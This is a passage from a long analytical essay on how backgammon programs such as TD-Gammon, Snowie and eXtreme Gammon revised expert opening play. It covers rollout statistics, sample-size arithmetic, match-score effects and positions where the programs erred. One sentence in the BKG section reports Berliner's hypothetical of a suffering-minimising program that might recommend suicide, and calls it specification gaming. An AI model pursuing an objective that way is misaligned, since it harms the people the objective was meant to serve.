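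The first game of the match suggests that players had also applied the program's advice too broadly. Bagai had to bring a hit checker back into play with a 2-1. TD-Gammon's first choice, at −.248, was to enter with the 2 and slot the 5-point with the 1. Hitting a blot came next at −.257, and Bagai's play was third at −.265. Neither Woolsey nor Bagai had included the slot in his list of plays worth considering. A comment written in the program's name joked that it had been teaching people to play safe in the opening, so that slotting there "never occurs to you". This is only a hint, since the differences are small and the remark is a joke, but two strong players seem to have treated a preference for splitting with three opening rolls a bit like a general rule against slotting.

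It is also unclear how much of the change was due to TD-Gammon. In his 2006 history, Robertie names it first and Jellyfish second. The Gammon Press credits "the arrival of the bots, first Jellyfish and then Snowie", and dates the widespread change to after that. Jellyfish was a commercial program, so players could check an opening for themselves instead of waiting for a magazine to print Tesauro's results. The 1992 article may have started the change without causing most of it.

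### How complete the switch was

Tesauro wrote in March 1995 that the split was now the near-universal choice and that slotting had "virtually disappeared from tournament competition". That same month, in *What are the best ways to play the opening rolls?*, Paik (1995) told a backgammon newsgroup that he had read this and it was news to him, and asked the experts there what they thought.

Woolsey answered two days later. He agreed that rollouts from Expert Backgammon, TD-Gammon and Jellyfish had given players new insights into the opening. But he described the slot and the split with a 2-1 as "the two most common plays" and said they seemed about equal. He thought the split was clearly better with a 4-1 and a bit better with a 5-1. Woolsey was one of the two experts whose praise of TD-Gammon Tesauro had quoted at length in his article, so distrust of the program doesn't explain his view.

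Keith's survey of online play, which covers the years 1994 to 2004, also shows that plenty of people still slotted.

| Opening roll | Slot share, 1983 survey | Woolsey's view, March 1995 | Slot share online, 1994–2004 | Split share online, 1994–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 100% | about equal | 35.6% | 60.1% |
| 4-1 | 98% | split clearly better | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| 5-1 | 100% | split a bit better | 23.8% | 72.8% |

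The two surveys aren't directly comparable. Robertie looked at 16 of the best players in the world, while Keith's sample was mostly advanced players and experts who played online. Keith also pooled ten years of games, and some players who slotted with a 2-1 late in that period may have been following newer programs. Tesauro could be right about the top tournaments of 1995 and still give the wrong impression of how good players in general played.

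The older way of playing an opening 5-3 almost disappeared. In Robertie's survey, 65% of players made the 3-point with 8/3, 6/3 and 35% played the older 13/10, 13/8. Woolsey reported in 1995 that the older play had proved "vastly inferior" in the rollouts. In Keith's survey, only 1.2% of players still used it, while roughly a fifth to a third still slotted with the ace rolls. Slotting was most common on the rolls where Woolsey thought the two plays were equal, and least common where he thought the split was clearly better.

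Some of the remaining slotters may have had good reasons. Woolsey told Paik that a player might do better with an "inferior" opening that suits their style, and that the score in a match can change the value of a play. With differences this small, someone who enjoys complicated positions and handles them well could easily gain more from slotting than they would lose according to the rollouts.

### What tournament results could show

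According to Tesauro, tournament successes helped persuade people to split, but simple arithmetic shows that they can't have been good evidence. If splitting with a 2-1 was better by .018 points per game, as TD-Gammon's estimates implied, the number of games needed to detect the difference would depend on how widely the results of single games vary.

In a later rollout of the slot by Keith, about 71.7% of games ended in a single win for one side or the other, 26.9% in a gammon and 1.4% in a backgammon. The average result is close to zero, so the variance is roughly

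.717 × 1² + .269 × 2² + .014 × 3² = 1.92

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 1.39 points per game. The same calculation for the split gives 1.36. *Understanding Uncertainty* (Bower, 2001) discusses a rollout of a different early position that had a standard error of about .0035 after the equivalent of 150,000 games. This implies a standard deviation of .0035 × √150,000, which is also about 1.36.

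To compare two plays, one has to combine the uncertainty in both averages. With n games of each play, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.39² + 1.36²) / √n = 1.94 / √n

By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Setting 1.96 × 1.94 / √n equal to .018 gives n ≈ 45,000 games of each play. A comparison of that size would still meet the standard only about half the time, since luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Raising the chance to four in five takes about 92,000 games of each play.

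No tournament circuit produces that much evidence. The opening roll can't be a double, which leaves 15 possible rolls, so a 2-1 starts one game in 15. Collecting 90,000 games that start with a 2-1, half with each play, would take about 1.35 million games. Tournament players also use the doubling cube, which makes the results vary more.

A single player's experience is even weaker evidence. Someone who plays 3,000 games in a year will open with a 2-1 in about 100 of them, and the opponent will do so in about another 100. Switching from the slot to the split would gain that player an average of 1.8 points over the year, but the standard deviation of the results in those 100 games is about 14 points. The player could not notice the improvement, and would be nearly as likely to have a better year after switching from the split to the slot.

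Bower's article shows how easily a small sample can mislead. He took a simple race in which exact calculation gives one play a 35.22% chance of winning and another 34.48%. With no gammons involved, that is a gap of about .015 points, close to TD-Gammon's figure for the 2-1. He had Snowie play out each position 36 times and repeated this ten times. The better play finished alone in first place in two of the ten trials. Over the combined 360 games, the worse play was ahead by 36.4% to 35.6%. Bower pointed out that anybody who checked the standard errors would have seen that the result gave only 59% confidence in the wrong play.

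Before computers, the most serious players ran trials like these by hand, playing a position over and over and recording the results. Zare observed that this takes too long, and that players who misplay later positions may get a meaningless answer however patient they are. So in 1992 there was probably no body of careful human testing to check the program against.

Tournament results are better at exposing serious mistakes than small ones. If splitting had been worse by 0.2 points per game, around 360 games of each play would have been enough to show it, while a gap of 0.05 would have taken about 5,800. The early adopters' successes were therefore some evidence that splitting wasn't a serious mistake, but people had played that way for so long that nobody had much reason to think it was.

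Results also depend on who is playing. Robertie wrote that in the 1970s the pure style seemed to be better because its advocates were winning. Those players slotted, but they were also strong players with new ideas about the rest of the game, and the slot may have contributed nothing to their wins. The players who first tried the split in the 1990s were top players too. Tournament success thus appeared to support slotting and then, about twenty years later, splitting. At least for the 2-1, the evidence was much too weak to show which play was better in either period.

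The same arithmetic applies to the programs' rollouts. Tesauro described the usual method as playing each position out several thousand times. With 5,000 games of each play and no correction for luck, the standard error of the difference is .027, which is larger than the gap between the plays. Truncating games or adjusting for luck could have reduced that error, and the gaps for a 4-1 and a 5-1 may have been wider. But an early rollout of a 2-1 could quite easily have put the wrong play first by chance, even if the program had no weaknesses. Woolsey warned Paik that luck could affect rollouts considerably "even with large sample sizes", which is one good reason to call the two plays equal.

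### Adoption and confirmation

If players couldn't have told from their own results which play was better, those who switched must have relied on something else, most likely the rollouts. The timing fits, since the 1992 article came first, and Robertie's description of why people changed fits too. Woolsey's post gives another example. He used to slot the 4-point with an opening 5-2, but gave the play up because it "did not survive the rollouts".

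This doesn't mean that the players were foolish. A rollout was probably the best evidence anyone had. But it changes what their adoption can add to the case for the program. The question is how much more likely players were to adopt the split if it was better than if it was worse, given that they had seen a rollout in its favour:

odds after adoption = odds before × P(adopt | split better, rollout favours it) / P(adopt | split worse, rollout favours it)

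Players who just follow the rollout are equally likely to adopt the play whether the rollout is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and their adoption is no evidence. If a few of them would notice an error, the play might catch on 90% of the time when the rollout is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who gave the split odds of 3 to 1 after reading the rollout should then move to about 3.2 to 1 after seeing everybody switch. These percentages are invented, but the fraction has to be close to 1 whenever players can't easily detect the error themselves, so a hundred players copying one rollout should count as much closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

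How quickly and widely experts adopted a play doesn't help much either in judging whether it was right. According to Robertie's 1983 article, the switch to making the 3-point with a 5-3 was a matter of fashion. Jason Lester began doing it, Magriel soon followed, and within a few months it seemed that everyone was. No computer was involved, though the programs' results later supported the play. The earlier switch to slotting was at least as complete, but the programs' results were clearly against it, at least for the 4-1. Experts were quick to copy a successful player or a respected program, which spread both good and bad plays.

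Experts can add something when they bring in information that the program didn't supply. The holdouts did this when they objected that slotting leads to more back games, which gave people a specific weakness to test. For the 4-1, Woolsey suggested that a builder on the 9-point already gives a player so many good rolls next turn that the slot isn't needed, which anyone can check by going through the 36 rolls. His argument doesn't prove that the split is better, because it leaves out what happens after a hit, but its strength doesn't depend on TD-Gammon. He offered no such argument for the 2-1, where he thought the choice was about even.

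## What stronger programs said about the same three rolls

Anyone could test the holdouts' objection about back games as the programs improved. If weak back-game play had made the slot look worse than it was, estimates for the slot should have risen with each better program, while estimates for the split should have changed much less. This is roughly what happened, and by 2006 the slot was again the preferred play with a 2-1, though not with a 4-1 or a 5-1.

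### How poor back games could distort a rollout

In *Opening Rolls*, Woolsey (1995) listed several cautions about the programs' results, the first being that a program weak in back games "might downgrade early slotting plays". Robertie later recalled that the argument was plausible but that nobody really knew whether it was right.

The opponent hits the slot about 42% of the time, and after another hit or two the player's best plan is sometimes a back game. A program that misjudges back games can go wrong here in two ways. It may steer towards some other kind of game when the back game was right, or it may play the back game and mistime it. Either way it scores fewer points from the position than a strong player would, and the rollout counts the shortfall against the slot. The split leads to fewer back games, so it suffers less. The error in the comparison is therefore

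(share of back games after the slot − share after the split) × points lost per back game

As an invented example, suppose the slot leads to five more back games in every hundred than the split does, and the program loses 0.3 points through misplay in each. The rollout then undervalues the slot by .05 × 0.3 = .015 points compared with the split. The real gaps between the plays are about a hundredth of a point, so an error of that size is enough to reverse their order.

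This error is systematic, so neither playing more games nor correcting for luck would remove it. However, the objection holds only if the program plays a back game worse than it plays against one, because otherwise its mistakes on the two sides would cancel out.

Even a large rollout can fail to settle which play is better. In the newsgroup thread that Slayton started in August 2000, Michael Manolios reported a Jellyfish rollout of 95,904 games that favoured the split with a 2-1 when playing for money. Six years later, Keith used a stronger program, with fewer than half as many games for each play, and got the opposite answer.

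### The estimates from 2000 to 2012

The table shows three groups of rollouts for money play. Gregg Cattanach posted the first in Slayton's thread. The second comes from *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, and the third from eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)*, where gammons count even if no one has doubled. A "ply" is a unit of look-ahead, and the programs count plies differently.

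| Date | Program and settings | Roll | Slot | Split | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Not named; "extensive" rollouts | 2-1 | −.011 | +.001 | split by .012 |
| 2000 | Same | 4-1 | −.033 | −.002 | split by .031 |
| 2006 | GNU Backgammon 0.14, 2-ply, no cube, 46,656 games | 2-1 | +.0088 | +.0045 | slot by .004 |
| 2006 | Same | 4-1 | −.0063 | +.0024 | split by .009 |
| 2006 | Same | 5-1 | −.0031 | +.0056 | split by .009 |
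| 2012 | eXtreme Gammon 2.00, 4-ply, with cube, 46,656 games | 2-1 | +.0120 | +.0038 | slot by .008 |
| 2011 | eXtreme Gammon 2.00, 3-ply, with cube, 2,592 games | 4-1 | −.0121 | −.0052 | split by .007 |
| 2011 | eXtreme Gammon 2.00, 3-ply, with cube, 5,184 games | 5-1 | −.0093 | +.0102 | split by .020 |

Users of eXtreme Gammon worked together to compile its figures, which were last updated in November 2013 (eXtreme Gammon, 2011). In *Rough and Ready Rules for Rookies*, Reichert (2021) still described them as the most accurate data available.

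Between 2000 and 2006, the estimates for the split rose by only about .004 for both the 2-1 and the 4-1, while those for the slot rose by .020 with a 2-1 and .027 with a 4-1. Cattanach's program had rated the 4-1 slot below 13/8, a passive play that stacks a checker on the 8-point, but in Keith's rollouts the slot beat 13/8 by .0285. The error in the older figures seems to have been mostly in those for the slots, as one would expect if the objection were right.

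This is good evidence for the objection but doesn't prove it. Robertie wrote that the slots rose in value as the programs got better at back games, but the programs were also improving at other things, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of back games separately. Cattanach didn't name his program or its settings, so either could account for some of the change.

The doubling cube may also have contributed to the reversal. Woolsey had warned that the early rollouts left it out. The eXtreme Gammon entry for the 2-1 lists win and gammon percentages as well as equity. Putting those percentages through the cubeless formula gives the slot a lead of only .0022, compared with .0081 when the cube is included. The larger lead with the cube makes sense because a slot that works gives the player a strong position early, which is a good time to double. The cube can't explain the whole reversal,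 because GNU Backgammon preferred the slot even without it.

In 2000, sensible players could think the trend favoured the split. A poster in Slayton's thread who signed himself Dean accepted that the programs might undervalue slots, but he noted that each generation played back games better than the last and the split still came out ahead. His own rollout of the 2-1 had the split ahead by .016. Robertie's new book of problems, published the same year, nevertheless recommended the slot with a 2-1, and another poster said that most of the good players he knew were slotting with it. As late as 2004, according to Reichert, Walter Trice summarised the programs' advice for rolls that neither make a point nor run as "never slot and always split".

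### How secure each result is

With a 2-1, both later programs rated the slot ahead by more than the random error. Their remaining systematic error probably doesn't change this result. If they still play back games too weakly, they undervalue the slot, and correcting that would widen its lead.

The same reasoning makes the split's lead with a 4-1 less secure, since better back-game play could reduce it further. Keith noticed the gap shrinking as programs got stronger and thought the slot might one day prove better. The eXtreme Gammon rollout was too small to settle the matter. Each estimate had a margin of error of about .011, larger than the gap between them, and the program calculated an 80% chance that the split was better. Programs are still improving. The developer of BGBlitz, another backgammon program, released a test version with a stronger engine in February 2026 (BGBlitz, 2026).

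With a 5-1, the split led in both sets of rollouts, by more in eXtreme Gammon's than in Keith's, so the slot did not keep gaining on every roll as programs got stronger. But the two sets treat the cube differently, and the margin of error on the eXtreme Gammon gap is about .01.

The table below uses Keith's figures to break down each of the slot's advantages or disadvantages into the three parts of the equity formula.

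| Roll | Wins | Gammons | Backgammons | Slot minus split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +.0124 | −.0053 | −.0028 | +.0043 |
| 4-1 | +.0032 | −.0091 | −.0028 | −.0087 |
| 5-1 | −.0060 | −.0013 | −.0014 | −.0087 |

The slot is worse than the split by the same amount with a 4-1 and a 5-1. With a 4-1, the slot wins slightly more games but loses about one percentage point more gammons. With a 5-1, it is worse mostly because it wins fewer games.

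### What the other checker is doing

Robertie attributed the different results to the builder's position. His rule was that the more of a player's next rolls are already good, the less the player should risk to improve the rest. With a builder on the 9-point, most rolls are already good, so slotting gains little. A builder on the 11-point adds few good rolls beyond 4-1, which makes the 7-point, and 6-3, which makes the 5-point. The player needs more good rolls, so the slot is worth the risk.

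This rule works well for the 2-1 and the 4-1 but not for the 5-1. A fourth checker on the 8-point does even less than one on the 11-point, so the rule implies that a player should be keenest to slot with a 5-1. But it ignores whether the builder helps cover the slot. A checker on the 11-point can cover the blot with a 6, while a fourth checker on the 8-point adds no new covering number, because the three already there cover with a 3. Slayton had guessed in 2000 that this was the trouble with slotting a 5-1. Donald Kahn, another poster, added that if the opponent hits the slot after a 2-1, the checker on the 11-point gives the player a useful 6 to keep fighting for the 5-point.

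Both parts of the explanation fit Keith's breakdown. The 5-1 slot has the least support and is the only one that wins fewer games than the split. The 4-1 slot has good support but exposes a second blot, and it loses the most extra gammons.

Robertie also judged the 4-1 slot to be wrong "by a substantial margin" and the 5-1 slot to be a reasonable alternative. The rollouts don't support that ranking. Keith's gaps for the two rolls were identical, and eXtreme Gammon's gap was larger for 5-1, though its 4-1 figure is imprecise. Robertie worked out his explanation after seeing the results, so fitting two of the three rolls supports it only modestly.

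### The same rolls at two match scores

Tournament matches run to a fixed number of points, and the score can change the best play. If both players need one point, a gammon is worth no more than an ordinary win. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 1 away* covers this case, and its *Opening at 4 away* covers a player who needs four points against an opponent who needs one. The program rescales equity at each score, so the figures are only roughly comparable with those for money play.

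| Roll | Both need one point | Opener needs four, opponent one |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | slot by .0146 | split by .0341 |
| 4-1 | slot by .0032 | split by .0428 |
| 5-1 | level (.0001) | split by .0421 |

The first column is what Keith's breakdown would suggest for the 2-1 and the 4-1, where slotting wins more games but gammons offset some or all of that advantage.

The cube probably explains the second column. The trailing player has nothing to lose by doubling at the first chance, because any loss ends the match. If the leader declines, the trailing player needs three points instead of four, which still takes two doubled wins unless one is a gammon, so declining hurts the leader very little. The leader can decline when the slot has worked and play on when it hasn't, so the trailing player keeps the risk of slotting but loses most of the reward. If the trailing player starts out needing only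 three points, a declined double leaves them needing two, which they can get from one doubled win. In eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 3 away*, the slot with a 2-1 is ahead again, by .0301.

A one-point change in the score can reverse which play is better, and by a larger margin than any in the argument about money play. The claim that "the split is right" is therefore incomplete without the score, and tournament players could learn only so much from the early money rollouts.

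### How much of the correction survives

TD-Gammon rated the split higher for all three rolls. The later rollouts for money play support that ranking for two of them but reverse it for the 2-1, where TD-Gammon's 1994 estimate put the split ahead by .018.

Equities give a better measure than counting rolls. By Keith's figures, a player who switched from slotting to splitting on all three rolls gained .0087 with each 4-1 or 5-1 and lost .0043 with each 2-1, a net gain of .0131 over one of each roll. Switching only on the 4-1 and 5-1 would have gained .0174, so a player who followed TD-Gammon got about 75% of the available improvement, or 69% by eXtreme Gammon's figures. If these estimates are right, following the program was better than slotting every time, but following Woolsey's 1995 advice, which excepted the 2-1, was better still.

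The split gains very little. In a thousand games, a player opens with each of the three rolls about 33 times, so at a dollar a point, switching to the split on all three would earn between 44 and 61 cents in total.

A player could easily recover that much from opponents' mistakes. Reichert advises slotting with all three rolls, for money as well as in matches, because many opponents reply badly to bold openings. He used a short set of rules that splits by default as a rough model of a cautious player. Its timid splits in reply to openings that slot or bring two builders down accounted for 33 mistakes, the largest losing .081. He also found that always slotting with an ace roll in a match to five points loses at most .05 at any score.

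### Copying the split into other positions

The imitators' larger losses probably came from positions where the program had never recommended the split. *Split or Slot?* (The Gammon Press, 2015) reports that players who copied the new openings concluded that slotting was an error except in a few bizarre circumstances, and then began to miss strong slots later in the opening and in the middle game. This is a teacher's observation rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the hint from the 1994 match between Woolsey and Bagai.

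The article gives an example in which a player with an awkward, stacked position faces a strong home board and rolls a 2-1. The slot, 13/11, 6/5, is right by a wide margin. Splitting invites an attack and raises the player's chance of losing a gammon from about 20% to about 28%. It would have to win at least 4% more games to make up for that, and nothing in the position suggests that it could. The quiet play, 13/10, leaves only five shots, against 13 for the slot, but doesn't do enough to build a blockade.

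The split can be wrong as early as the second roll. In Reichert's example, the opponent opens with a 5-4 and plays 13/9, 13/8, which puts two more checkers within range of the blots a split would leave. If the player then rolls a 4-1, the best play is to slot, and the split, which is correct for an opening 4-1, loses .081.

TD-Gammon gave rankings and equities but no reasons, so players had to work out how far the preference extended. Three opening rolls were too few for them to see that the preference depended on the opponent's builders and home board. At a dollar a point, splitting with that 4-1 reply costs eight cents, so six to eight such mistakes would cancel what a player gained over a thousand games by copying the program's openings correctly.

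## Plays that experts had dismissed or never considered

Splitting with the ace rolls revived an earlier play and gained very little. In 1995, Tesauro gave a second example that looks much stronger. TD-Gammon's choice contradicted everything experts believed about the position, and the program's rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point, about five times its estimate for splitting with a 2-1.

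### Sylvester's 4-4

Joe Sylvester was the highest-rated player in the world when he reached the final of the 1988 World Cup. During the match he rolled 4-4, and because doubles count twice, he had four 4s to play. He held the 8-point and the 11-point on his own side of the board and the 21-point in his opponent's home board. The opponent had a blot on Sylvester's 4-point.

Sylvester moved two checkers from the 8-point to the 4-point, hitting the blot and making the point, and two from the 11-point to the 7-point. Players write this as 8/4*(2), 11/7(2), where the asterisk marks the hit. The three commentators, world-class players Kent Goulding, Bill Robertie and Nack Ballard, all approved. Tesauro thought it hard to imagine a good human player making any other play.

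TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two 4s to play 21/17(2), moving its rear checkers forward. By the usual standards this was worse. It gave up a good anchor, because a hit checker can re-enter on the 21-point but not on the 17-point, which lies outside the home board. It also left two checkers on the 11-point, where they block less than they would on the 7-point.

Tesauro concluded that most players had underrated the 17-point as an advanced anchor. He didn't explain why it was better than they thought, but one likely reason is that the opponent had to use half of the next roll to bring in the hit checker, which made it a good time to move the rear checkers up. From the 17-point, those checkers also need only a 6 to reach safety on the 11-point. But one position is weak evidence for a general rule, and players had already applied the program's opening advice too broadly.

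### How far to trust the tenth of a point

Luck probably doesn't explain the result. If Tesauro played out each position 5,000 times, the random error in the comparison was about .03, less than a third of the gap. But the rollout used TD-Gammon to test its own choice, so any errors in how it evaluated these positions would have affected the rollout too.

That misunderstanding would have to be large to reverse TD-Gammon's verdict on the 4-4. Between 2000 and 2006, better programs changed the estimated gap between the slot and the split by about .02 with a 2-1 or a 4-1. The article *Snowie 4* reports a bigger change in a position with a 2-2 to play, where Jellyfish rated one play .002 better than another and Snowie later rated it .05 worse. Reversing the verdict on the 4-4 would take an error twice as large as that change.

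Early rollouts left out the doubling cube, which could make them favour the wrong play. Strehl describes an example from Zdenek Zizka, one of the world's top players. If nobody can double, Zizka's play wins more games, gammons and backgammons than the correct play, and loses fewer of each. With the cube in play, it is a major error. A rollout without the cube would favour Zizka's play however many games it ran.

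Nobody appears to have published a later program's rollout of Sylvester's position, although it would be easy to do. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* describes how one player used eXtreme Gammon to check every position in a book that had relied on Jellyfish, and had a friend run full rollouts where the quick analysis raised a doubt. It would be best to roll out Sylvester's position with two programs that were trained differently, such as GNU Backgammon and PureTD.

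Tesauro wrote that most experts were willing to accept that TD-Gammon's play "must be correct", but they were relying on TD-Gammon's rollouts, as with the openings.

### The beginner's 6-4

One way of playing an opening 6-4 is much better confirmed, though it gains much less. The player makes the 2-point with 8/2, 6/2, which experts treated as a sign of inexperience for most of the twentieth century. In comments collected by Keith, Georges Mabardi called it "the novice-point" in 1930, and in 1987 Robertie still considered the point too deep to be useful so early in the game. Experts objected that the play uses two checkers that could help make better points. The 2-point is also six spaces from the 8-point, so the two can't be part of the same six-point prime.

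The usual alternatives were running with 24/14, or splitting and bringing down a builder with 24/18, 13/9. In March 1995, after seeing rollouts from three programs, Woolsey wrote that the "once laughed at" play came out about equal to both. He recommended learning it because opponents probably wouldn't know how to respond.

Keith's 2006 rollouts with GNU Backgammon put it slightly ahead. Breaking the equities into the parts of the usual formula shows where the experts had gone wrong:

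| Opening 6-4 | Wins | Gammons | Backgammons | Equity | Players' choice, 1994–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/2, 6/2 | −.0038 | +.0123 | +.0017 | +.0102 | 27.3% |
| 24/18, 13/9 | +.0068 | −.0002 | +.0003 | +.0069 | 37.0% |
| 24/14 | +.0130 | −.0134 | +.0007 | +.0003 | 35.0% |

Making the 2-point wins the fewest games of the three plays, as the critics would have expected. It makes up for this by winning more gammons, because each extra home-board point makes it harder for a hit checker to re-enter. The player wins a gammon in 15.4% of games after making the 2-point, compared with 11.8% after running.

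The old advice is still right when gammons don't matter. Making the 2-point is .0168 worse than running if both players need one point to win the match, but it is the best of the three plays by .0278 if the player needs a gammon and the opponent doesn't. So the experts had identified a real drawback but gave too little weight to the chance of winning a gammon.

In money play, the play beats the split by only .0033. Keith also cites a rollout with the doubling cube in which the three plays came out very close, so Woolsey's "about equal" is probably still the best summary. The play didn't deserve the laughter, but players lost almost nothing by ignoring the 2-point for sixty years.

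### The feared 5-5

Everyone agreed on playing 13/8 with the 5 of an opening 5-2, and before the 1990s experts were unanimous that the 2 should be 13/11. They avoided 24/22, which splits the rear checkers, because the opponent might roll 5-5, hitting both and making two home-board points at once. Oswald Jacoby and John Crawford called the split "a really bad play" in 1970, and Phillip Martyn told readers in 1976 never to make it.

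A 5-5 comes up once in 36 rolls, though. Even if the player lost a full point more to it after the split than after the usual play, the average loss would be 1/36, or .028 points, and the split could make that up on the other 35 rolls. In Keith's rollouts it did, finishing .0055 points ahead. It even lost fewer gammons, 13.3% against 14.1%. Woolsey had also reported in 1995 that the split came out a bit better.

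Keith concluded that expert opinion had been "dead wrong" for decades. That is a fair description of the ban on the split, but the play experts preferred was only slightly worse than splitting. By the time of his survey, 42.7% of players were splitting.

### BKG 9.8's 5-1

A program can surprise its makers without learning anything. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, developed a backgammon program called BKG with hand-written rules. In July 1979, version 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, 7–1 in a seven-point match in Monte Carlo for a $5,000 prize.

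Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, gave the general form of the program's evaluation:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each F measures a feature of the position, such as how well one side is blockading the other. Each A is the weight given to that feature in the current kind of position, and it changes gradually as the game develops. BKG scored the position after each legal move this way and played the move with the highest score, without looking any further ahead.

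The surprising move came in the fifth and last game, which *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) describes for a general audience. BKG was playing a back game, so it needed to avoid bringing its other checkers home too soon. Being hit can help, because the hit checker has to travel around the board again. With a 5-1, the obvious play was 13/7, leaving a blot that Villa might hit as his last rear checker escaped.

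BKG played 13/8, 3/2 instead, which broke up part of its defences and left blots in its home board. BKG would gain time for the back game if Villa hit them, and could make new points and trap his last checker if he missed. The move surprised the programmers, but the experts watching applauded and judged it correct.

BKG's programmers had written every rule, but the program combined about 30 strategies, each with a weight that depended on the position, and nobody could work out the total by eye. Berliner thought he was still slightly better than BKG, but he found that at least 5% of the times he consulted it, its move was better than the one he had in mind.

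Hand-written scores can produce bad surprises too. An earlier version of BKG divided positions into classes and scored each class differently. Near a boundary between classes, the program could badly weaken its position to stay on the side with the better score. Berliner also described a program that minimises suffering, calculated as the intensity of pain times its duration. If the program could control the duration, it might recommend suicide. This is an early description of specification gaming without learning.

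### What the applause was worth

The experts in Monte Carlo judged the 5-1 themselves, with no rollout to defer to. They also criticised the program, and thought BKG was wrong to accept a double in the third game. In the second game, they thought Villa was wrong to decline one. Berliner later tested Villa's decision by playing the position out, and *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979) reports that he told the *Pittsburgh Press* the experts were right. Because the experts had given their opinion before his test, this agreement is better evidence than the later adoption of TD-Gammon's openings.

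Berliner doesn't report a similar test of the 5-1, so nobody can say how much it gained. The spectators had come expecting to laugh at the program, so they may have overrated its good plays. BKG's win doesn't show that the 5-1 was a good play either. Villa hit a blot at once, and BKG later abandoned its back game and fell behind in the race. Even after a run of good rolls, its chances were only about 20%, and it won by rolling a 6-6 at the end.

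Experts also disagreed about another of BKG's moves in that game, when it rolled a 2-2 and gave up its back game to reduce the risk of losing a gammon. Berliner wrote that the professionals present widely approved. Barclay Cooke, who had long argued against breaking up the rear checkers without good reason, called the play "cowardly". In *The Computers*, Cooke (1980) argued that holding both defensive points would have given BKG a better chance of winning and that the gammon risk was "largely an illusion". He pointed out that winning the game didn't make the move right, and left the final word to the analyst Danny Kleinman.

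### How the four plays compare

| Play | Estimated gain | Objection | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-4: hit, then 21/17(2) | nearly .1 | worse anchor, weaker block | TD-Gammon's own rollout |
| 6-4: 8/2, 6/2 | .0033 | takes two checkers out of play | rollouts by several programs |
| 5-2: 24/22, 13/8 | .0055 | the danger of 5-5 | rollouts by several programs |
| 5-1: 13/8, 3/2 | unknown | none from the experts watching | their judgement on the spot |

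Sylvester's 4-4 has the largest estimated gain but some of the weakest confirmation, because the estimate comes from a single program evaluating its own move. If the play is right, it would be a much more important correction to expert judgement than the 6-4 or the 5-2. Evaluations by several programs have supported those two plays, but a player who got either of them wrong would lose very little.

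It is also the only one of the four plays where the experts' reaction is a guess. The commentators approved of Sylvester's play, but Tesauro doesn't say that anyone asked them about 21/17(2). He wrote that traditional thinking "would reject" it, which is plausible given what experts believed about anchors. However, failing to think of a move is different from rejecting it. BKG's programmers hadn't expected 13/8, 3/2 either, and the experts in the room immediately saw its purpose. The only way to know what Goulding, Robertie and Ballard would have thought of TD-Gammon's play was to show it to them before they saw the rollout.

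## Positions where the programs were wrong

People who cite TD-Gammon usually leave out the positions where a program disagreed with strong players and the players were right. Experts knew of such positions from the start. Woolsey and Robertie, whose praise Tesauro quoted in 1995, also told him about TD-Gammon's weaknesses. Woolsey rated its positional judgement far above his own but still claimed "a definite advantage" over it in small technical areas. Robertie saw minor errors in its endgame play and its use of the doubling cube.

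### Where counting beats estimating

In a technical position, a patient human player can work out the chances that matter by going through the dice rolls for each play. One of Woolsey's examples was bearing in against an anchor, which means bringing the last checkers home past a point the opponent still holds, ideally without leaving a blot. The safest play is usually the one that leaves the fewest bad rolls next turn. A small change, such as having three checkers on the farthest point instead of two, can make several more of the 36 rolls bad.

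TD-Gammon's network estimated a position's value from the arrangement of the checkers, without counting bad rolls. It had learned to give similar arrangements similar values. This usually helps in choosing a play, because the errors are also similar and cancel when plays are compared. But it probably hurts against an anchor, where two positions can look almost identical and still differ in how many rolls are bad. Jay Scott (2001) suspected in *The Neural Net Backgammon Programs* that the values of technical positions change less smoothly with the network's inputs, which would make them harder to learn.

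Woolsey's other example was building a home board when the opponent can't interfere. Here too the player has to count, placing the spare checkers so that as many rolls as possible fill the next gap. Scott's list also includes races, where neither side can hit the other and plays differ only in how efficiently they bring the checkers home and off. He noted that technical mistakes usually make little difference to a player's chances. That may be one reason self-play was slow to correct them, since the luck of the dice hides the effect of a small mistake on any single game.

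In a case from 2002, a human found such an error by counting rolls. Frank Talbot made a play in the final of the Japan Open that the quick evaluation of Snowie 4, then the newest version, rated .125 points worse than moving his rearmost checker up one space. Albert Silver pointed out in *Snowie 4* that Talbot needed to reach the 20-point and that 13 rolls would do it: the eleven that contain a 4 and the two ways of rolling a 3-1. The program's play would have left only 11. A rollout then put Talbot's play within .005 points of the best play and the program's choice .084 points behind the best.

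Programmers could fix many of these errors by adding calculation. Tesauro expected a search one step deeper to remove many of TD-Gammon's endgame mistakes, and later programs used exact tables for the end of the game.

Timing proved more stubborn. It matters most when each side has checkers trapped behind the other's prime. Both players have to keep moving something, and the one who runs out of spare moves first must break up their own prime and let the other side escape. A network that looks only at the current board has to guess who that will be. Woolsey (2000), in *Using the Bots*, gave an example from one of his own matches, in which he thought his opponent, White, should redouble. Snowie's answer changed as it looked further ahead:

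| How Snowie judged the position | White's equity without the cube | Redoubling compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | −.007 | worse by .387 |
| One roll ahead | +.228 | worse by .166 |
| Two rolls ahead | +.352 | worse by .028 |
| Rollout of 72 games | +.405 | better by .075 |

Snowie had originally stopped at the first row because, without any look-ahead, it rated redoubling as clearly wrong. This was the most confident of the four answers and the furthest from the rollout. Woolsey checked it only because it seemed absurd. A few turns later in the same game, Snowie would have accepted a redouble when a rollout showed that declining was better by about .43 points.

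### Why doubling was harder than moving

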